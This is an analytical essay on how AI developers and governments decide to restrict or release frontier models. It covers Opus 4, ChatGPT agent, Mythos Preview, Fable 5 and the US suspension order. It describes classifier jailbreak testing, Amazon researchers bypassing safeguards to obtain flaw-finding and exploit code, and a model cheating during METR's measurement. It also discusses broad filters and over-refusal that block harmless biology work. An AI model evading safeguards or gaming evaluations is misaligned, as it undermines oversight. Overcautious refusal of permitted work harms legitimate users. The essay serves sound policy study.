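A low score with good elicitation leaves a risk of 1.4 per cent, which is low enough to host the model but not quite low enough to publish it. The true threshold for publication would be even lower, because people can keep using downloaded models for more than two years.

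Even a hosted release is only partly reversible, since a developer cannot take back advice that an attacker already has. Someone could also steal the weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes defences against theft, such as limiting how fast data can leave the company's systems and requiring two people to authorise sensitive actions. Competitors might also copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers (distillation), and Anthropic warns that these copies could circulate without safeguards.

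Releasing a model provisionally while an uplift trial runs resembles the FDA's accelerated approval of drugs. In a post, METR proposes regular trials of this kind but excludes cases where the stakes between trials are intolerably high, the next trial is too far off, or the release can't be undone.

The proposal also falls short of accelerated approval. The FDA requires drug companies to run a follow-up trial, but no regulator requires this of AI developers. Accelerated approval depends on positive evidence that a drug probably works, whereas a developer with a low score relies on a failure to find danger. Confirming a drug's benefit can take years, and a developer would have retired most models by then.

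METR also advises companies to build safeguards before an evaluation shows they need them, because recent filters for biological and chemical weapons content probably took teams of engineers months to develop. If a developer got a dangerous result before its filters were ready, it would have to either withdraw the model or leave it available without them while engineers built them.

### Adding safeguards without proof of danger

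In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models. The company's policy required these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, make or use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 could give such help, but said it could no longer rule that out.

Anthropic cited Opus 4's clearly better performance than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tasks, including ones about acquiring a virus. It also cited reports from some outside red-teamers that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, improved less on the same evaluations, and Anthropic judged that it was not near the threshold.

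This evidence could support Anthropic's claim. Better scores on proxy tasks weaken the argument that a model is too incapable to be dangerous, but they do not measure what people would achieve with it. The laboratory trial that summer found no significant uplift from models of the same generation, but it was too small to show that the safeguards were unnecessary.

Anthropic had reasons for the decision besides the scores. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it had decided to apply the safeguards to its next leading model even if it had not established that they were needed, partly to gain experience with them. The safeguards also had fairly small drawbacks. The main one was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers, which at first blocked only a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic expected few false alarms and a moderate increase in computing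 costs. If a restriction's drawbacks are small compared with the loss it might prevent, a small risk of that loss is enough to justify it.

Anthropic also said it might remove the safeguards if further evaluation showed Opus 4 was below the threshold. The decision was therefore a provisional restriction, the reverse of accelerated approval. A deadline for that evaluation would have been useful, because a company that has already put its safeguards in place has less reason to find out whether it needed them.

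In July 2025, OpenAI similarly applied the safeguards for its "High" biological risk threshold to ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and operate a computer. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says OpenAI did this without "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is how the company defines the threshold.

The test results were mixed:

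| Evaluation | Result for ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|
| 350 questions on virology problems, some with images | No better than earlier models, all of which beat the average human score of 40% |
| 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols | Best of the models tested, but below the median expert score of 42% |
| Questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Above the score that four in five experts with doctorates fell below (63%), but below the experts' consensus answers (80%) |
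| Ten very hard questions that depend on searching the literature | Four correct, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3 |

The difference on the ten hard questions is weaker evidence than it looks, because SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong. That choice favours almost any other model.

Seven biosecurity experts who each spent a few hours with the model saw substantial potential for uplift, particularly for graduate students with laboratory experience. They also found that it gave wrong details that could delay a partly trained attacker by months. Their opinions are useful for deciding whom to include in a trial, but nobody compared people with and without the model.

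OpenAI mainly argued that its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and that a series of small improvements could take a model across it even if none seemed important by itself. Such accumulation weakens the common argument that a new model is safe because it is barely more capable than the last one. If each of five releases adds two percentage points to a novice's chance of success, a developer that compares each model only with its predecessor might never notice the total increase of ten points. Comparing every new model with a fixed baseline, such as the 2021 tools named in OpenAI's threshold, would avoid this problem.

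*Risky Business*, a commentary from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as the kind of precaution other developers should copy. OpenAI used almost the same wording when it applied the safeguards to its next major model, GPT-5.

### Releasing a model because of its safeguards

Anthropic went further in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners that maintain important software. The model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. These exploits are much stronger evidence of danger than a high score on a set of questions, because exploiting a real flaw in widely used software is a step in an actual attack.

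The evidence could not show whether a general release would help attackers or defenders more, which depends largely on how fast companies repair their software. It did support giving defenders a head start, though probably a short one, since Epoch AI's scale put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 only about four months behind Mythos Preview.

Anthropic states that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, did not require it to withhold the model. It judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would have been low even if it had released the model to everyone. A company can therefore have good reasons to restrict a model even when its own thresholds do not require it to, but outsiders then have no rule to check its judgement against.

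In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave trusted partners the same model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. It did so despite judging that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic also concluded that the model did not cross the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

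The case for releasing Fable 5 depended on its classifiers. When they detected a request about cybersecurity, or almost anything to do with biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, had told Transformer in early 2025 that once models can do dangerous things, developers have to show that their countermeasures work.

Anthropic reported several tests of the classifiers. Fable 5 made no progress in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, but nobody was trying to evade the safeguards in those tests. One outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request to get past safeguards, and the model complied with none of the harmful requests. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours.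 However, AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test.

A test of safeguards is also a surrogate, because the testers stand in for every attacker who will try later. Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of three per 1,000 hours. The chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is then

e⁻³ ≈ 5 per cent

The result makes a rate above three per 1,000 hours unlikely but doesn't rule out a lower one. At two per 1,000 hours, attackers who spent a combined 10,000 hours would find 20 on average. The calculation also assumes that attackers are no more skilled than the testers, and AISI's progress suggests that skill matters at least as much as time.

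Anthropic accepts that it probably cannot prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough to find that it can detect and stop misuse before it spreads, and to help, it began keeping all records of these models' use for 30 days. The evidence supports this more modest claim better than the claim that the safeguards will hold. But the hours testers spent looking for jailbreaks do not show how quickly Anthropic would notice a successful one. The company could measure that by having testers use a working jailbreak without warning the staff who monitor for misuse.

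### The US government's intervention

Three days after the release of Fable 5, the US Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals from using either version. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

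The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all eight Anthropic tested, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

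Amazon's report was good evidence that one technique could get past the filters. To justify withdrawing the model, someone also had to show that the technique gave attackers more than they could get elsewhere. Anthropic said it did not. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but other researchers could check it because competitors' models were among those that reproduced the exploit.

The government may have had better reasons than the report. If a technique gets a model to reveal simple flaws, it might also work for serious ones, and trying it on harder tasks would show whether it does. Anthropic replies that it sets its filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the reported jailbreaks got into this margin without reaching anything dangerous.

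Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites a report in which an official said the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences. This is an argument for delay, like Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos Preview, and the relevant evidence would be how long it would take to strengthen those defences. The article accepts that dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold.

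Anthropic found a less disruptive remedy by training a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, although it also blocked ordinary programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Withdrawing the model therefore prevented only whatever harm the technique would have caused in the two weeks or so before the fix, and every customer lost access to the model for longer than that.

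Anthropic argued that if governments applied the same standard to everyone, no leading developer could release a new model, because every safeguard in use is open to some narrow jailbreak. It has begun drafting a scale to rate the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The ratings would be based on how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would presumably have scored low on the first measure. Anthropic's partners also develop or sell AI models, so outside experts would need to test the scale before regulators relied on it.

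OpenAI faced similar pressure. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it released the model more widely in July after officials agreed. The biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* (2026) reports that METR could not reliably measure the capability of one version of the model. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Its estimate was 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left out the affected attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. This measure covers general ability, not help with attacks, so it could not have settled whether to release the model. But the range shows how much one scoring choice could change a decision based on a threshold.

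### What the law requires of evaluations

Ten days before the controls on Fable 5, President Trump signed an executive order on testing leading models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the order's statement that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing. The legal publication Just Security adds that the government could not have created a licensing system without authority from Congress.

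The government has approved releases one at a time. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Critics on the left and the right describe this as de facto licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it involuntary preapproval. The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but wants Congress to attach conditions, including public disclosure and court review.

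The order does give evaluations a formal role. Reddy explains in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order directs national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. Developers can then ask whether an unreleased model falls within the voluntary framework.

A benchmark is well suited to deciding which models to examine more closely, because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary review. Using the same score to block a release would need much stronger evidence. Keeping the questions secret stops developers from training on them, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the benchmark measures anything useful.

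The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. Developers must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model to find weaknesses. The act's voluntary code of practice also calls for evaluations with external validity, meaning that their results hold outside the test. External validity is close to the requirement that a surrogate predict the final outcome, but researchers have not yet validated any capability evaluation in that way.

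California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model has reached a threshold for catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. New York has a similar law.

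Neither the European nor the Californian law names a particular test or sets a pass mark. That seems sensible while nobody knows which score corresponds to which danger, but a developer can then comply by accurately reporting results from an unvalidated benchmark. The reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues goes further by requiring developers to say what evidence would have changed their conclusion.

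*Five Things* reports that Connecticut and Virginia have passed bills concerning independent verification organisations, which would assess developers' models separately from any political decision about them. Several research groups have also published a standard, AEF-1, for showing that an outside evaluator had enough independence and access to produce meaningful findings. Independent testers would be less likely to choose methods that favour the developer, but they would still need evidence that their tests predict harm.

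### Who should have to prove what

In support of precaution, *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* argues that missing a real biological danger does far more harm than a false alarm, so waiting for the strongest kind of evidence carries a risk that critics seldom consider. Good evidence also tends to arrive after developers have replaced the models it concerns.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) also argues that precaution let the company release the model sooner. Blocking almost all biology questions gave people with other uses for Fable 5 immediate access, while building more precise filters first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

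That choice made Fable 5 less useful to biologists. *Five Things* reports that its author could not get the model to do anything remotely related to biology, including interpreting data from a standard technique for analysing molecules. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the filters, which cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. Anthropic acknowledged that the model was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development, and it is setting up separate access for vetted researchers.

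The company's own examples show why it is hard for a filter to separate good uses from bad ones. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating toxic components of snake venom, and to make a live vaccine against a dangerous germ, they have to grow it. Restrictions that slow this kind of work may also lead to deaths, which count against restriction along with lost sales and frustrated customers.

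A benchmark called BioTIER gives some idea of the trade-off. It contains some biology questions that a model should refuse and others that it should answer. *Five Things* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 refused 95 per cent of the dangerous questions but answered only 82 per cent of the harmless ones, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all the harmless ones and refused 49 per cent of the dangerous ones. Suppose that one biology question in 1,000 is dangerous. For every 1,000 questions, the stricter model would then refuse

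dangerous: 0.95 − 0.49 = 0.46 more

harmless: 0.18 × 999 ≈ 180 more

or about 390 harmless questions for each extra dangerous one. That could be a good bargain if the dangerous question came from someone capable of starting an epidemic, and a poor one if it came from a curious student. The real ratio is probably lower, because people who write such benchmarks tend to choose harmless questions that look suspicious. Another new refusal test, which uses longer and more realistic tasks, gave very different results, so tests of safeguards need validation as much as tests of capability do.

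Critics of precaution can also point out that 85 per cent of the high-scoring models in the calculation at the start of this discussion are harmless. A mistaken restriction is hard to notice, because nobody sees the research that scientists would have done. An attack might expose a mistaken release, though in biology an attack could take many years to happen or never come.

The evidence a developer needs should therefore depend on how much harm the restriction does. If a narrow filter does one hundredth as much harm as it would prevent, it is justified when the risk is above 1 per cent. A low score with good elicitation leaves a risk of 1.4 per cent, so the developer should keep the filter, and anyone who wants to remove it should have to show that the model is safe. Anthropic's first safeguards for Opus 4 were light restrictions of this kind. If blocking a whole field of science or withdrawing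 a model does a fifth as much harm as it would prevent, the threshold is 20 per cent, and a high score, which leaves a risk of 15 per cent, does not justify the restriction.

METR argues that researchers should shift effort from proving that current models are safe to working out how to tell whether future models are dangerous. That work would help most where restrictions hinder many legitimate users, since a trial that found little uplift could return a model to thousands of scientists. Developers that impose a broad block should have to pay for such trials and give independent researchers access to the model without its filters. The biologists affected by the block cannot run the trials themselves because it keeps them from using the model.
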